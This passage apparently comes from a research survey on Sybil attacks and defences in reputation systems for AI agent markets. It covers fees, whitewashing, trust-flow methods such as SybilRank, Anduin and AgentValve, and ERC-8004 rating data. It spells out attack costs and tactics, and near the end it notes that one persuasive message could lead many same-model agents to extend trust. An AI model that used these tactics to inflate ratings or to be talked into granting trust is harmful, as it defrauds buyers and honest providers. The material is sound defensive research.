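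The platform can control where the walk starts. If all new identities together receive 1% of the starts, creating more of them cannot raise an attacker's score by more than one percentage point. If every identity is equally likely to be the starting point, an attacker with enough of them can, at a typical setting, push its own score to almost 85% and everyone else's to nearly zero.

The same method works for ordinary ratings. Suppose ratings from new accounts together count for 10% of an agent's score, and established accounts rate the agent 80 on average. New accounts that all give 100 can then raise the score only to 82, however many there are. But honest newcomers share that 10% with the fake accounts, which can easily outnumber them. A patient attacker can also open accounts now and use them once they count as established.

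Each defence against Sybil identities has to drop at least one premise of these theorems, and each has its own cost.

| Defence | Premise it gives up | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A default outcome that holds unless everyone objects | The rule treats all options alike | One voter can block a change |
| More weight for trusted or established raters | The rule treats all raters alike | Honest newcomers have little say |
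| Fees, deposits or computing puzzles | Extra identities are free | Some honest raters drop out |
| A limit on the damage | Nobody gains anything from extra identities | Some manipulation remains |
| A credential that each person can get only once | One party can hold many identities | Everyone depends on the issuer |

### When an extra identity costs something

Even a small cost for extra votes changes the theory of voting considerably. Wagman and Conitzer assume that each voter casts one vote for free and pays *c* for each extra one, and that getting the preferred option is worth 1. A false-name-proof rule then only has to ensure that no extra vote raises an option's chance of winning by more than *c*.

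They found the best such rule for two options. If everyone votes for the same option, it wins. Otherwise the leading option wins with probability ½ + *c* × (its lead in votes), up to a maximum of 1. If *c* is 0.15, an option that leads by 3 votes to 2 wins 65% of the time, and one that leads by four or more votes always wins. As the number of voters grows, the chance that the majority's choice wins approaches 100%, because narrow leads become rare. With free votes it would approach 50%, because the rule would almost always pick the winner by coin toss.

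The number of voters this takes depends on *c*, the price of an extra account relative to what the voter stands to gain. If an extra account costs $1 and winning is worth $1,000, *c* is 0.001 and an option needs a lead of 500 votes to be sure of winning. About 2,500 voters would produce that lead if 60% of them favoured the option. In an evenly divided crowd, the lead is typically around the square root of the number of voters, so a lead of 500 would take about 250,000 voters. A platform also has to set the price for the voter with the most at stake, because an amount that deters a user with a mild preference won't deter a provider whose business depends on the result.

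The good result disappears if voters can share the cost. Suppose *c* is 0.15 and the vote stands at 2 to 2. If both supporters of one option buy an extra vote, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 80%, so each pays 0.15 for a gain of 0.30. Wagman and Conitzer also found the best rule that resists such coalitions, but it performs poorly. If *c* is 0.1 and the minority makes up at least a third of a very large electorate, the rule picks the minority's choice at least 40% of the time. Holders of a cryptocurrency token tied to an agent would have an obvious reason to form such a coalition.

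For an average score, the influence formula turns the same idea into a condition. If each identity costs *c* dollars and reaching the threshold is worth *B* dollars to the attacker, the attack loses money when

*c* × *n*(*t* − *m*)/(*v* − *t*) > *B*

If a score of 90 would bring the provider in the example with 20 fake ratings $500 of extra business, the fee would have to be more than $25 per identity to make the faking unprofitable. For an agent with 2,000 honest ratings, a fee of more than 25 cents would be enough. A uniform fee therefore protects established agents much better than new ones. It would protect hardly anyone on the ERC-8004 registries, where the median cost of faking or destroying a reputation was at most about five cents.

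The fee a platform charges may differ from the price an attacker pays. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) mostly assumes a fixed price per identity, but notes that if people all buy identities from a third party, the price can depend on how many the others want. If someone sells old accounts for ten cents each, an attacker can keep paying ten cents until those accounts run out, even if the platform raises its sign-up fee to $1.

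A platform can charge a deposit instead of a fee and keep it if it catches the account cheating. A deposit costs honest raters less than a fee of the same size because they get it back, but it also costs less for attackers who expect to avoid being caught. If the deposit is $10 and the platform catches one fake account in five, each fake costs an average of $2, plus the use of the money while the platform holds it. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, point out that a deposit also needs a central authority to decide who has misbehaved, while a plain fee doesn't. That authority might well confiscate the deposits of the thousand users who honestly sent in the same complaint template.

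Proof of work requires each new identity to spend processing time on a computing puzzle, like those Douceur considered. It has the weakness he found, which is that a puzzle an old phone can solve takes a data centre very little effort. The work also earns nobody any income, whereas a fee at least moves money from one party to another. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* observes that researchers who propose such tests usually aim to discourage attacks rather than prevent them, and that this isn't enough where an attack needs only a few identities. Two can be enough in the anonymity network Tor, and four were enough to hide a skill under ClawHub's early rule.

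Traupman mentions another way to make sign-up harder, the CAPTCHA, a test meant to be easy for people and hard for software. It makes little sense where many legitimate raters are software.

### What a fee does to honest raters

The main objection to any of these charges is that they apply to honest raters too. A provider may earn thousands of dollars from a better score, while a customer gets nothing for reporting a bad translation, so even a small fee may deter the customer from reporting it.

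Friedman and Resnick show the problem with a model of a community that charges an entry fee. Each dollar matters a hundredth as much to wealthy members as to poor ones. Members typically stay for ten rounds, which is worth 10 units, so a poor member will pay at most 10 to join. Cheating once brings an extra unit, but the cheater then has to pay the fee again to return under a new name. The fee has to be more than 100 to deter a wealthy member from cheating, and a fee that high keeps the poor out.

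Refunding the fees doesn't quite fix this. If the platform divides them equally among its members every round, an average member eventually recovers the cost, but someone who joins to file one rating and then leaves does not. Regular payments would also give people a reason to keep accounts they no longer use.

Raising an identity fee can also fail to add protection if it deters honest raters, because an attacker needs fewer fakes when there are fewer honest ratings. In the earlier example, a fee of ten cents makes the attack cost $2. If raising the fee to $1 cuts the honest ratings from 20 to two, the attacker needs only two fakes and still pays $2.

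Wagman and Conitzer avoid much of this by assuming that the first vote is free. They justify this by supposing that everyone already has an account for some other reason and that only additional accounts take effort. That fits a platform whose users hold old, active accounts, but not an open registry where a key takes a moment to create and the operator can't tell a user's first key from their fiftieth.

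Fees seem easiest to justify between businesses, or between agents that already pay for each other's services, because the fee can be small compared with the transaction. They are much harder to justify for complaints about harm, since a person whose medical records were leaked by an agent, for example, shouldn't have to pay to report it.

### Starting again under a new name

Rated agents, as well as raters, can exploit identities that are easy to create. An agent with a bad record can drop its name and register again, which is called whitewashing. In *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, Friedman, Resnick and Sami (2007) treat whitewashing as a separate threat from Sybil attacks. A whitewasher needs only one identity at a time, so limiting how many identities a party can hold at once wouldn't stop it.

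Whitewashing, where an agent registers again to escape a bad record, limits how much a low score can penalize it. If new agents start at 50 out of 100, any agent rated below 50 is better off registering again, unless registering costs more than the improvement is worth. A platform that wants bad ratings to have consequences therefore has to treat newcomers almost as badly as known offenders.

Friedman and Resnick calculated how much this distrust reduces members' payoffs. In their model, members meet in random pairs, and each can deal fairly or cheat. Each gets 1 if both are fair and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the fair partner loses 1. Every round, a share α of the members leaves and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the full record of every name.

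If names are permanent, members can punish anyone who cheated in the previous round, and in equilibrium everybody deals fairly. A cheat who can freely take a new name escapes punishment by returning as a newcomer. Members could threaten to stop cooperating altogether as soon as anyone cheats, but this threat fails if people sometimes make mistakes, because in a large community somebody makes one almost every round.

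The strategy that works is for established members to cheat newcomers part of the time. Newcomers accept this because they will soon be established themselves. A member who cheats and takes a new name is treated as a newcomer again. The average payoff per round is then about 1 − α/(2 − α), compared with 1 for permanent names. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does significantly better in a large community with occasional mistakes.

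If a tenth of the members leave every round, the loss is about 5%, and established members have to cheat newcomers about 58% of the time to make whitewashing unprofitable. The loss rises to about 14% if a quarter leave. Markets for AI agents could well have high turnover, since launching a new agent takes little effort.

In practice the dues are usually milder than outright cheating. New sellers on eBay may have to accept lower prices, and a newcomer to online card trading may have to send the first card and hope that the other trader reciprocates. A new translation agent might offer its first jobs at a loss. Even an excellent agent that has never had another name has to do this, because clients can't distinguish it from a poor agent that re-registered yesterday. Friedman and Resnick's proof implies that a discount is less wasteful than limiting newcomers to small jobs, because the client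 gains the money that the newcomer gives up.

In their model the public record is accurate, but Sybil identities can falsify it, which makes whitewashing worse. An agent that returns under a new name with twenty invented clients has a good record from the first day and skips the dues, while honest newcomers still face them. An agent can also skip the dues by buying an established name. This would be possible in the ERC-8004 registries, which record each agent as a token that its owner can transfer.

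An entry fee makes the dues explicit but has the drawbacks already described. Friedman and Resnick prefer names that are free but irreplaceable. An intermediary would give each person one such name per community, using cryptography so that it never learns which name belongs to whom. People could still join under ordinary names, but others would distrust them for doing so. In the model, this restores full cooperation and excludes nobody, rich or poor. However, it relies on the intermediary as the trusted authority that Douceur's theorem requires.

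## Weighting raters by their links to trusted parties

A client that already trusts some parties can give each stranger's ratings only as much weight as the stranger's connections to those parties support. Such a rule isn't symmetric, so an attacker gains nothing by copying the whole network. It relies on an honest party's trust being much harder to win than an account is to open.

### How a cut limits influence

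Trust can be modelled as a network of links. Each link has a capacity, which is the amount of trust one party extends to another, in votes, dollars or some other unit. A client's trust flows outwards along these links. If the client trusts a broker up to 50 units and the broker trusts a translation agent up to 10, the translation agent can receive 10 units by that route. Other routes can add to this, as long as no link carries more than its capacity.

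*AgentValve* gives an example in which two links, each with a capacity of 10, lead from honest agents to an adversary. These are attack edges, meaning links of trust or payment from an honest party to an identity that the attacker controls. The adversary registers four Sybil identities and sets the capacity of the links among them to 1,000. Any trust that reaches the four identities still has to cross one of the two attack edges, so together they can receive at most 20 units. The limit would be the same for ten thousand identities. To receive 30, the adversary needs an honest agent to extend it another 10.

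A cut is a set of links that separates one part of a network from another. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the largest possible flow between two points equals the capacity of the smallest cut between them, so nothing the attacker builds behind the attack edges can increase the flow across them beyond those edges' total capacity. Like a cap on the combined weight of new accounts, this limits how far an attacker can move a score without requiring anyone to identify the fakes.

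### From EigenTrust to SybilRank

EigenTrust, a 2003 method for file-sharing networks, uses a random walk like Hopcroft and Sheldon's, but always restarts it from trusted members. A member's score is the share of time the walk spends on that member. If the walk restarts with probability 0.15 at each step, it stays among Sybil identities for fewer than seven steps on average after crossing an attack edge, which limits their total score.

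However, the attacker can decide which of its identities benefit. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues found in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* that dense links among Sybil identities push selected ones up EigenTrust's ranking. EigenTrust also strongly favours members close to the trusted ones. In a simulation with 10,000 honest accounts, more than 9,400 received so little trust that their scores looked the same as those of Sybil accounts.

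*SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) is designed to limit how many Sybil identities an honest member accepts. Its links join people, such as colleagues or relatives, who trust each other not to launch a Sybil attack. Each member sends a route of fixed length through the network and accepts a stranger if their routes cross. Fixed tables determine each route's path, so routes that enter a member by the same link follow the same path from then on.

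Two honest members' routes nearly always cross. Routes from Sybil identities must pass through an attack edge, where they merge. Only one identity can register at each step of the merged route, which limits how many Sybil identities get in. The limit is loose. In a simulated network of a million members, it let in nearly 2,000 Sybil identities per attack edge.

Two years later, *SybilLimit*, by Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, reduced the number of Sybil identities accepted to about ten for each trust link between the attacker and an honest member. In theory, this number grows only with the logarithm of the network's size. An attacker would need nearly 100,000 such links before its identities outnumbered a million honest members, compared with about 500 under SybilGuard. The paper also proves that methods relying on the same property of social networks can't do much better, because they will always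 accept some constant number of Sybil identities per link.

SumUp (2009) applied the idea to votes. A trusted party collects votes as a flow through the network, and links far from the collector carry one vote each. With high probability, this limits the number of bogus votes to the number of attack edges, so someone with 5,000 accounts and 30 attack edges gets about 30 votes. The method works only if the collector is far from the attacker, and Cao and colleagues point out that this requirement makes it harder to choose a collector.

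Bazaar (2011) did the same for online marketplaces. As Ramji and colleagues describe it, Bazaar calculated how much could flow from buyer to seller through the market's payment history and treated a purchase as safe only if that amount exceeded the price. It set capacity aside during the purchase and removed it if the buyer reported fraud. A seller with a thousand invented customers could therefore cheat honest buyers only up to the capacity of the links from those buyers to the seller and the invented customers.

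Cao and colleagues built SybilRank (2012) to help a social network's moderators decide which accounts to inspect. It first places trust on accounts that staff have checked. In each round, every account divides its trust equally among its friends. If this went on indefinitely, trust would spread to all accounts, including the fakes, in proportion to their number of friends. SybilRank stops early, when trust has spread through the honest part of the network but little has leaked across the attack edges to the fakes. It then ranks accounts by trust per friend.

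If attack edges are placed at random and the honest part of the network is well connected, the number of Sybil accounts that outrank honest ones is at most proportional to the number of attack edges times the logarithm of the network's size.

Cao and colleagues tested SybilRank on Tuenti, then Spain's leading social network, with 11 million users. Moderators checked samples from the bottom of the ranking. Nearly all of the lowest 50,000 accounts were fake, as were about 90% of the lowest 200,000. Only about 5% of the accounts that users had reported were fake. Checking the lowest 200,000 accounts would take an estimated 570 hours and find 180,000 fakes. Finding that many through user reports would take 10,300 hours.

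Just above the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts, the share of fakes dropped to about 50% and then to 10%. Fakes with many real friends ranked higher, where moderators would have to look through mostly honest accounts to find them.

### Do real networks fit the assumptions?

All these guarantees require few attack edges, and those from SybilGuard to SybilRank also require the honest part of the network to be fast mixing. This means that a random walk's position becomes nearly independent of its starting point after a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the network's size. If honest people form loosely connected groups, the few links between two groups look much like the attack edges around a cluster of Sybil identities.

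The evidence on how fast social networks mix is divided. Yu, Gibbons and colleagues found that walks of 10 to 20 steps were enough on two social networks, Friendster and LiveJournal, and on DBLP, a database of computer science papers in which co-authors are linked. But *Systems Applications of Social Networks* (2017) describes broader measurements from 2010, which showed that some networks mix more slowly than others and that, within the same network, walks from some members converge more slowly than those from others. It recommends testing a network before relying on fast mixing.

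*Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) says the 2010 measurements showed that networks built on strong real-world trust, including DBLP, don't mix fast. The two results on DBLP may differ because a few badly connected members can slow mixing in the worst case without affecting most walks. Either way, the strong ties that are hardest to fake seem to form the networks where the whole approach's guarantees are weakest.

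Viswanath and colleagues showed in 2010 that the existing methods, though they work differently, all find the close-knit community around a trusted member. An honest person in another community can therefore look like a Sybil identity, and an attacker can do more damage by targeting its links at the trusted member's community. *The Sybil Attacks and Defenses* (2013) reports the conclusion that ordinary algorithms for finding communities could replace these defences.

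SybilRank addressed this by spreading its trusted accounts across the communities. Alvisi, Clement and Panconesi (2013), in *Sok*, used random walk theory to explain the connection and identified a community-finding algorithm with provable guarantees. They also favoured the more modest goal of vouching for the region around a trusted member instead of trying to sort the whole network into honest and fake.

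The other assumption, that attack edges are scarce, held up less well. Yang and colleagues studied about 660,000 Sybil accounts that the Chinese social network Renren had banned. At least 70% had no links to other Sybil accounts and had befriended only real users. The largest connected group had 63,541 accounts, with 134,941 links among themselves and 9,848,881 links to real users, or about 155 attack edges per account. A guarantee of at most ten Sybil identities per attack edge would allow nearly 100 million of them in this case, far more than the group contained.

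Real users accepted 26% of friend requests from these accounts, compared with 79% of requests from ordinary users. The attackers made up for the low acceptance rate by sending many requests, often to popular users, who are more likely to accept strangers. One program that automated the work cost $37.

Tuenti had the same problem a few years after the first test. Boshmaf, Logothetis and colleagues, in *Íntegro* (2015), ran SybilRank on a 2014 snapshot and found that only 43% of the 20,000 lowest-ranked accounts were fake. Some of the higher-ranked fakes had more than 300 friends, while the average for all users was 254. The set-up may explain part of the drop from the first test, because Cao and colleagues had first removed the links of accounts with extremely many friends, and the later paper describes no such step.

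Boshmaf and colleagues proposed Íntegro, which predicts which real users are likely to befriend fakes and gives their links less weight. It uses details such as a user's number of friends and time since their last update, which attackers can't change because they don't control these users' accounts. In the same test, 95% of the 20,000 accounts that Íntegro ranked lowest were fake. *Friend or Faux* (2020) describes a later method, tested on Facebook, that uses people's responses to an account's friend requests. It could identify new fakes after only a few requests. Both methods use the behaviour of honest users at the boundary between real and fake accounts, because the shape of the network alone was no longer enough to identify fakes.

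Friendships on a social network therefore make poor trust links. Payments might make better ones, because an attacker would have to pay an honest provider to get a link to it.

### Anduin: ratings from payments

Ramji and colleagues' system, Anduin, uses payments agents have already made and needs no reviews. Suppose a company's research agent regularly pays a weather service and now needs a translator. Anduin finds the weather service's other customers and the translators they pay. Every route to a candidate has three links: from the buyer to a provider it already pays, from that provider to another of its customers, and from that customer to the candidate. The capacity of each link is the amount spent over the previous 90 days.

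An attacker can create fake customers and have them pay its own translator. Because the attacker gets that money back, it loses little more than the transaction fees. But these customers appear on a route only if they also pay the weather service, and the attacker doesn't get those payments back.

Ramji and colleagues define three versions of the rating. Suppose the buyer has paid the weather service $4. One other customer has paid the weather service and the translator $8 each, and a second has paid them $1 each.

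- The strict version gives the translator a rating of 4, because no more than $4 can flow out of the buyer.
- The summed version counts each customer separately, which gives 4 + 1 = 5.
- The amplified version multiplies the buyer's $4 by the number of shared customers, two, and lets them divide the total as needed. This gives 8.

In all three versions, an attacker who pays *m* dollars to the providers the buyer knows can't raise its own provider's rating above *m*, however many identities it uses. The proof is a cut argument, in which every route to the attacker's provider passes through a link between a known provider and one of the attacker's customers, and the total capacity of those links is what the attacker paid. In the strict version, the rating also can't exceed what the buyer itself has spent.

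The proof assumes that no honest buyer has ever paid the attacker's provider. Ramji and colleagues argue that such a payment would reflect genuine service. The assumption is reasonable for a provider with nothing real to sell, but a provider could serve customers well for a while, earn a rating that the bound doesn't cover, and then start cheating.

The test of Anduin used payments made through x402, a system that lets software pay for a service as part of a web request. The main comparison was collaborative filtering, which counts how many of the known providers' other customers have paid the candidate, however little they spent. Of 136,646 buyers, 813 paid an established provider for the first time in the 30 days after the snapshot. The test checked whether each method would have ranked that provider first, then calculated the cheapest way for an attacker to take first place instead.

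| Rating | Put the provider chosen next in first place | Cost of first place for all 813 buyers | Cost of first place for the largest buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | $1.86 |
| Anduin, strict | 4.8% | $4,673 | $289 |
| Anduin, summed | 20.0% | $4,330 | $289 |
| Anduin, amplified | 22.8% | $8,259 | $291 |

The amplified version of Anduin is about as accurate as collaborative filtering, so its only advantage is that it costs 23 times as much to manipulate. The strict version has the strongest guarantee but is rarely right, because for 78% of buyers it gives several candidates the same rating.

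The $8,259 is 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent in total, but 79 of them accounted for 91% of that spending. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, so an attacker who put up $291 would make a profit by diverting 3% of that amount to a worthless service. If a buyer's agent chooses from a shortlist, the attacker only needs a place on it. Getting into the top 25 for all 813 buyers costs $554 under the amplified version and $50 under collaborative filtering.

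These figures may overstate the attacker's loss. Ramji and colleagues treat every payment to an honest provider as lost, but the attacker receives weather data or computing time in return and may be able to use or resell it.

Accuracy here means predicting what a buyer will pay for next, which is different from finding a provider that does good work. Anduin has no negative ratings. About half of the buyer-provider pairs in the data had only one payment between them, and some of those buyers may have left because the service was bad, but their payments still count in the provider's favour. Without negative ratings, a rival can't invent complaints about a provider, but it can still push that provider down the list by promoting others above it.

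Ramji and colleagues did the work at Circle, the company behind USDC, the digital dollar used for most x402 payments. Circle has a commercial interest in showing that payment records can support a reputation system. Readers can check the bounds from the proofs, but the attack costs come from a simulation on one young market. Nobody has yet tried to cheat Anduin for profit.

### AgentValve: limiting the money at risk

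*AgentValve* controls whether a payment may go through, rather than ranking providers. It also limits how much honest buyers can lose if the provider turns out to be a fraud.

Each link's capacity is an amount of money. If buyer E wants to pay provider C $5 and trusts C only through an intermediary B, the links from E to B and from B to C must each have at least $5 free. A program on the blockchain makes the payment and reserves $5 on each link in a single step, so no other payment can rely on the same trust in the meantime.

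E's feedback then determines what happens to the reservation:

- positive feedback frees the $5 on both links and adds $5 to a direct link from E to C;
- neutral feedback, or none before the deadline, frees the $5 and adds nothing;
- negative feedback permanently removes $5 of capacity from both links.

At any moment, honest agents can lose at most the total capacity of the attack edges, counting both open payments and any further payments the system would allow. *AgentValve* tested this with up to 10,000 Sybil identities. The money at risk grew in proportion to the number of identities under a rule that counted positive reviews, but didn't grow under AgentValve, as the proof implies.

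The limit caps losses at any one time, but total losses can exceed it. If a buyer doesn't notice a fraud before the deadline, the system frees the capacity and the provider can cheat again. Positive feedback also raises the limit. A provider that completes ten $10 jobs for a buyer and gets positive feedback each time builds a direct link of $100, and can then take $100 for a job it never does.

### How malicious complaints could drain trust

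Negative feedback destroys capacity, and AgentValve doesn't check whether a complaint is true. An attacker could therefore pose as a buyer, route payments through honest agents and complain every time. Enough false complaints could use up the trust between honest agents until they could no longer pay each other.

Two rules limit this. First, an attacker can route payments into the honest part of the network only over links it has earned by paying honest providers and giving them positive feedback. Buying $100 of services creates $100 of such links. Second, each path has a maximum length.

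Suppose a path can have at most six links. Each dollar of false complaint removes a dollar of capacity from every link on the path. One of these is the link by which the attacker entered, so at most five are between honest agents. An attacker who has bought $100 of services can therefore destroy at most $500 of trust between honest agents before it has to buy more. In general, the damage is at most the amount the attacker has paid honest agents times one less than the maximum path length. *AgentValve* notes that more careful accounting lowers the factor for six links from five to four.

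An attacker may lose less than it pays, because it keeps whatever it bought and a refund returns its money without removing the links. It can also target the most important links. In a network of 1,628 links reconstructed from transfers between owners of registered agents, removing the five most central links disconnected 30% of the pairs that could previously reach each other, compared with less than 1% when five links were removed at random. This test gave all links equal capacity and assumed that the attacker could reach the links it wanted, but it suggests that the total damage to links is a poor guide to the disruption.

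Shorter paths would reduce the damage but also block more honest payments. On the same network, limiting paths to two links let through only 13% of test payments. Allowing ten links and up to eight paths per payment raised this to 50%, but also raised the damage factor from one to nine. Another 44% of payments were impossible under any setting because the network didn't have enough trust to carry them. Denser artificial networks did much better, letting nearly all payments through with the looser settings.

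An attacker can also tie up capacity without complaining, by repeatedly making a payment and letting the deadline pass without giving feedback. Others can't use the reserved capacity while the attacker waits. *AgentValve* leaves this problem to future work.

A cheated buyer who gives negative feedback also loses capacity on its own link to the intermediary, which leaves it less able to pay others. Some buyers might therefore prefer to say nothing, and the fraudulent provider would then keep its capacity. Approving even a simple payment on Ethereum also costs about 4 to 21 cents in fees, which is hard to justify when the median x402 payment is one cent.

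### If a trusted party is compromised

Every method in this family starts by assuming that some parties are honest. AgentValve trusts a set of founding agents, while Anduin trusts every provider the buyer has paid. Anduin's assumption is much easier to violate, because one purchase is enough to make a provider "known". An attacker could sell the buyer a real, useful service and then use its "known" status to give weight to fake raters.

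Suppose the buyer has spent $1 at a service that the attacker owns. The attacker's invented customers can pay that service and get the money back. Under the summed and amplified versions, each of them can then add $1 to the rating of the attacker's second provider. This costs two transaction fees, or about 3.4 cents at the average fee in the study, so a thousand invented customers would add $1,000 for about $34. The strict version would limit the total gain to $1, but it seldom recommends the right provider.

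Using many trusted parties helps if only a few are bad. SybilRank divided its initial trust among the accounts that moderators had checked, so one mistake affected only a small share. But an attacker who knows which parties are trusted can concentrate on getting close to them, and both SybilRank and Íntegro became less accurate in simulations of this attack. An agent could keep some of its trusted parties secret, but on a public blockchain anyone can see which providers it pays, so its payments would probably reveal them.

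### Will AI make attack edges cheap?

Fake accounts could gain online friends cheaply even without AI. Boshmaf and colleagues cite a price of $26 or less for connecting fake accounts to 1,000 users, which is under three cents per user. The studies of Renren and Tuenti were also done years before language models could keep up friendly conversations with thousands of people. AI is therefore more of a threat to the stronger ties that SybilGuard relied on, such as those between colleagues. Building one used to take a person many hours, and a language model can now do much of that work. None of these studies tested accounts run by language models, so how much easier strong ties have become to build is unknown.

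Links based on payments should hold up better because AI doesn't reduce the money each payment requires. But AI may lower the net cost of those links. A company that runs thousands of agents already buys data and computing time from many providers. If it spreads those purchases over several names, it gets attack edges from its normal spending. AI also makes it easier to run many small services that do honest work until they have earned enough trust to be worth abusing.

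If many of the honest parties are AI agents that run on the same model, a message that persuades one of them to extend trust will probably persuade others too. The attacker then gains more attack edges without any more effort, and the cut no longer provides much protection. Each agent's principal could at least limit the loss from that agent by capping the trust it can extend to any new party, provided the agent can't raise the cap.

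### Honest newcomers

Newcomers have few links, whether or not they are honest. On Tuenti, 93% of users who had joined in the last 30 days had 46 friends or fewer, so Boshmaf and colleagues left these users out to avoid ranking them among the fakes. Anduin can't give a buyer any provider ratings until the buyer has paid someone, and it can't rate a provider until at least one of the relevant customers has used it. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start from a list of approved providers, but those buyers must then trust whoever writes the list.

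AgentValve lets a new provider buy its first link. For a non-refundable $10 fee, a founding agent extends the provider $10 of trust if the agent's budget allows. A fraudster who pays the fee and then steals $10 breaks even, while an honest provider can recover the fee from later business. New buyers can make their first payment through a founding agent without paying such a fee. Like other entry fees, the provider's fee may deter providers who want to do only a few small jobs.

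The problem is more serious for complaints, because someone harmed by an agent may never have paid anyone in the network, and a system that weighted complaints by trust links would ignore them. AgentValve accepts feedback only from the two parties to a payment, and Anduin accepts none. A platform that uses trust links for ratings needs a separate way for people without links to submit complaints, with evidence for someone to check.

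## Proof of purchase and the search for a common origin

Even if a platform knows nothing about who trusts its raters, it can require each rating to come with proof of interaction, which is evidence, such as a payment receipt or task record, that the rater dealt with the rated agent. It can also look for signs that several raters share an origin, such as a single wallet that funded them all, and count them as one. Travel sites and online shops have long used both methods. For AI agents, most of the evidence comes from ERC-8004, where hardly any ratings come with a receipt and most raters share a funding source with other raters.

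### Hotel guests and Amazon customers

Hotel reviews provided an early test of proof of purchase. *Promotional Reviews* (2014), by Dina Mayzlin, Yaniv Dover and Judith Chevalier, compared reviews of the same hotels on TripAdvisor, where anyone could post, and Expedia, where only people who had booked through the site could. The researchers assumed that honest guests would rate a hotel about the same on either site. If the gap between the sites varied with hotels' incentives to cheat, fake reviews were probably the cause, even though the researchers didn't try to identify individual fakes.

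Hotels with a competitor nearby had relatively more bad reviews on TripAdvisor than isolated hotels. The difference was larger when the competitor was an independent hotel with a small owner, which has less to lose than a big chain if it is caught faking reviews. These independent hotels also had relatively more five-star reviews on TripAdvisor. Requiring a booking therefore seems to have deterred some fake reviews, both positive and negative, although a hotel can still book its own rooms.

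Sellers can also get round a receipt rule by recruiting real customers. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes sellers on Amazon and other sites who find reviewers through Facebook and give them free products or commissions for five-star reviews. If the reviewer orders the product normally and the seller refunds the price privately, the site's records show a genuine purchase. A search for Sybil identities wouldn't catch these paid reviewers either.

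Osborne reports that the brokers who arrange these reviews have kept up as detection has improved, and that awareness campaigns do little to protect consumers. Platforms may also lack a strong reason to act. Canada's Competition Bureau is examining whether Amazon has a "business interest" in leaving fake reviews up, though it has made no finding against the company.

### How anyone can rate an agent on ERC-8004

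ERC-8004 is a standard for three public registries on a blockchain. One gives agents identities, one records feedback about them, and one is meant to hold independent checks of their work. To rate an agent, someone uses a blockchain wallet to send a transaction containing the agent's number and a value. They can add tags, such as "quality" or "speed", and a link to a longer document. The registry records the wallet's address. The rater can revoke the rating, but nobody can erase it.

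The deployed program bars only an agent's registered owner, and any operator the owner has approved, from rating that agent. It only compares addresses, so an owner can create another wallet, send it enough money for the transaction fee, and rate the agent from there. Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026) notes that the program requires no deposit and no minimum wallet age.

An early draft of the standard, which Ethereum published, required the rated agent to sign an authorisation before a client could leave feedback. The agent would normally do so when it accepted a task. This would have made it harder for a rival to post false complaints, but it would also have let an agent withhold authorisation from clients who seemed likely to complain. It would have done little to stop a dishonest agent from inflating its own ratings, since the agent could authorise clients it had invented.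 The draft warned that Sybil attacks could still inflate the reputation of fake agents. The deployed version does not require this authorisation.

The standard leaves Sybil resistance to whoever reads the ratings. Its built-in summary function makes the reader list the raters whose feedback should count, because an unfiltered average is open to Sybil attacks. A newcomer to the market has no way to make that list. The designers expected other companies to build reputation systems for raters, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found that these systems did not yet exist. Quicknode's website gives less weight to ratings from wallets with little history, but an attacker can get around that rule by waiting.

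### What the first 155,000 ratings contain

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* covers every ERC-8004 rating up to 13 May 2026 on Ethereum and two cheaper blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base. There were about 155,000 ratings of 34,461 agents.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Wallets that gave them | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
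| Ratings without evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of moving a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Raters flagged for a shared funder | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged raters | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after their removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The study's main text gives 15.5%, 72.3% and 89.4% for the last row instead, but the overall pattern is the same. The market has grown a lot since then. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin and Chen, 2026) analysed 386,665 registered identities, more than twice the 173,473 in the earlier data, and *AgentValve* counts over 550,000 by October. The table therefore describes the registries' first few months.

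The researchers counted a rating as having evidence if its linked document contained the identifier of a payment, a task or a software tool the agent had supplied. Many honest raters might not bother to add an identifier, so the researchers also looked at payment histories on Base. Only 6.2% of raters there had ever sent anyone the type of payment that x402 uses.

Some of the others may have paid from a different wallet or used a free service. But most of the rated agents don't seem to have offered a service, since only about 15% had a valid registration file that declared one. On Base, 11,800 of the rated agents had no link to a registration file, so a client couldn't have learned from the registry how to reach them. Together, the missing receipts and missing services make it likely that a large share of the ratings weren't based on any use of the agent.

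The costs in the table are low because most agents have almost no ratings, so a single top rating is enough to lift the median agent past 90. OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* examined Ethereum up to 9 June 2026 and found that about 95% of agents had no feedback. Of those that had some, 89% had only one rater. A median or trimmed mean can't protect an agent with one rating, because there are no others to compare it with. The paper also found that agents rarely rated each other, so these ratings provide little evidence about how AI raters behave.

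On Base, agents with traceable payments had received a median of $0.70, about 259 times the cost of the fake rating. That amount offers little incentive for theft, but faking a rating wouldn't cost more if an agent started handling larger sums.

When ratings have no fixed scale, a single rating can swing a plain average, even for an agent with a long record. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero.

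The lack of a fixed scale also makes honest ratings hard to combine. Under the same tag, some raters give marks out of 5 and others out of 100. On Base, 957 ratings with the tag "miner-vouch" all have the value 1, which seems to mean "yes". An average on a scale of 0 to 100 would count each of these endorsements as a very low rating.

### Does a shared funder mean a single party?

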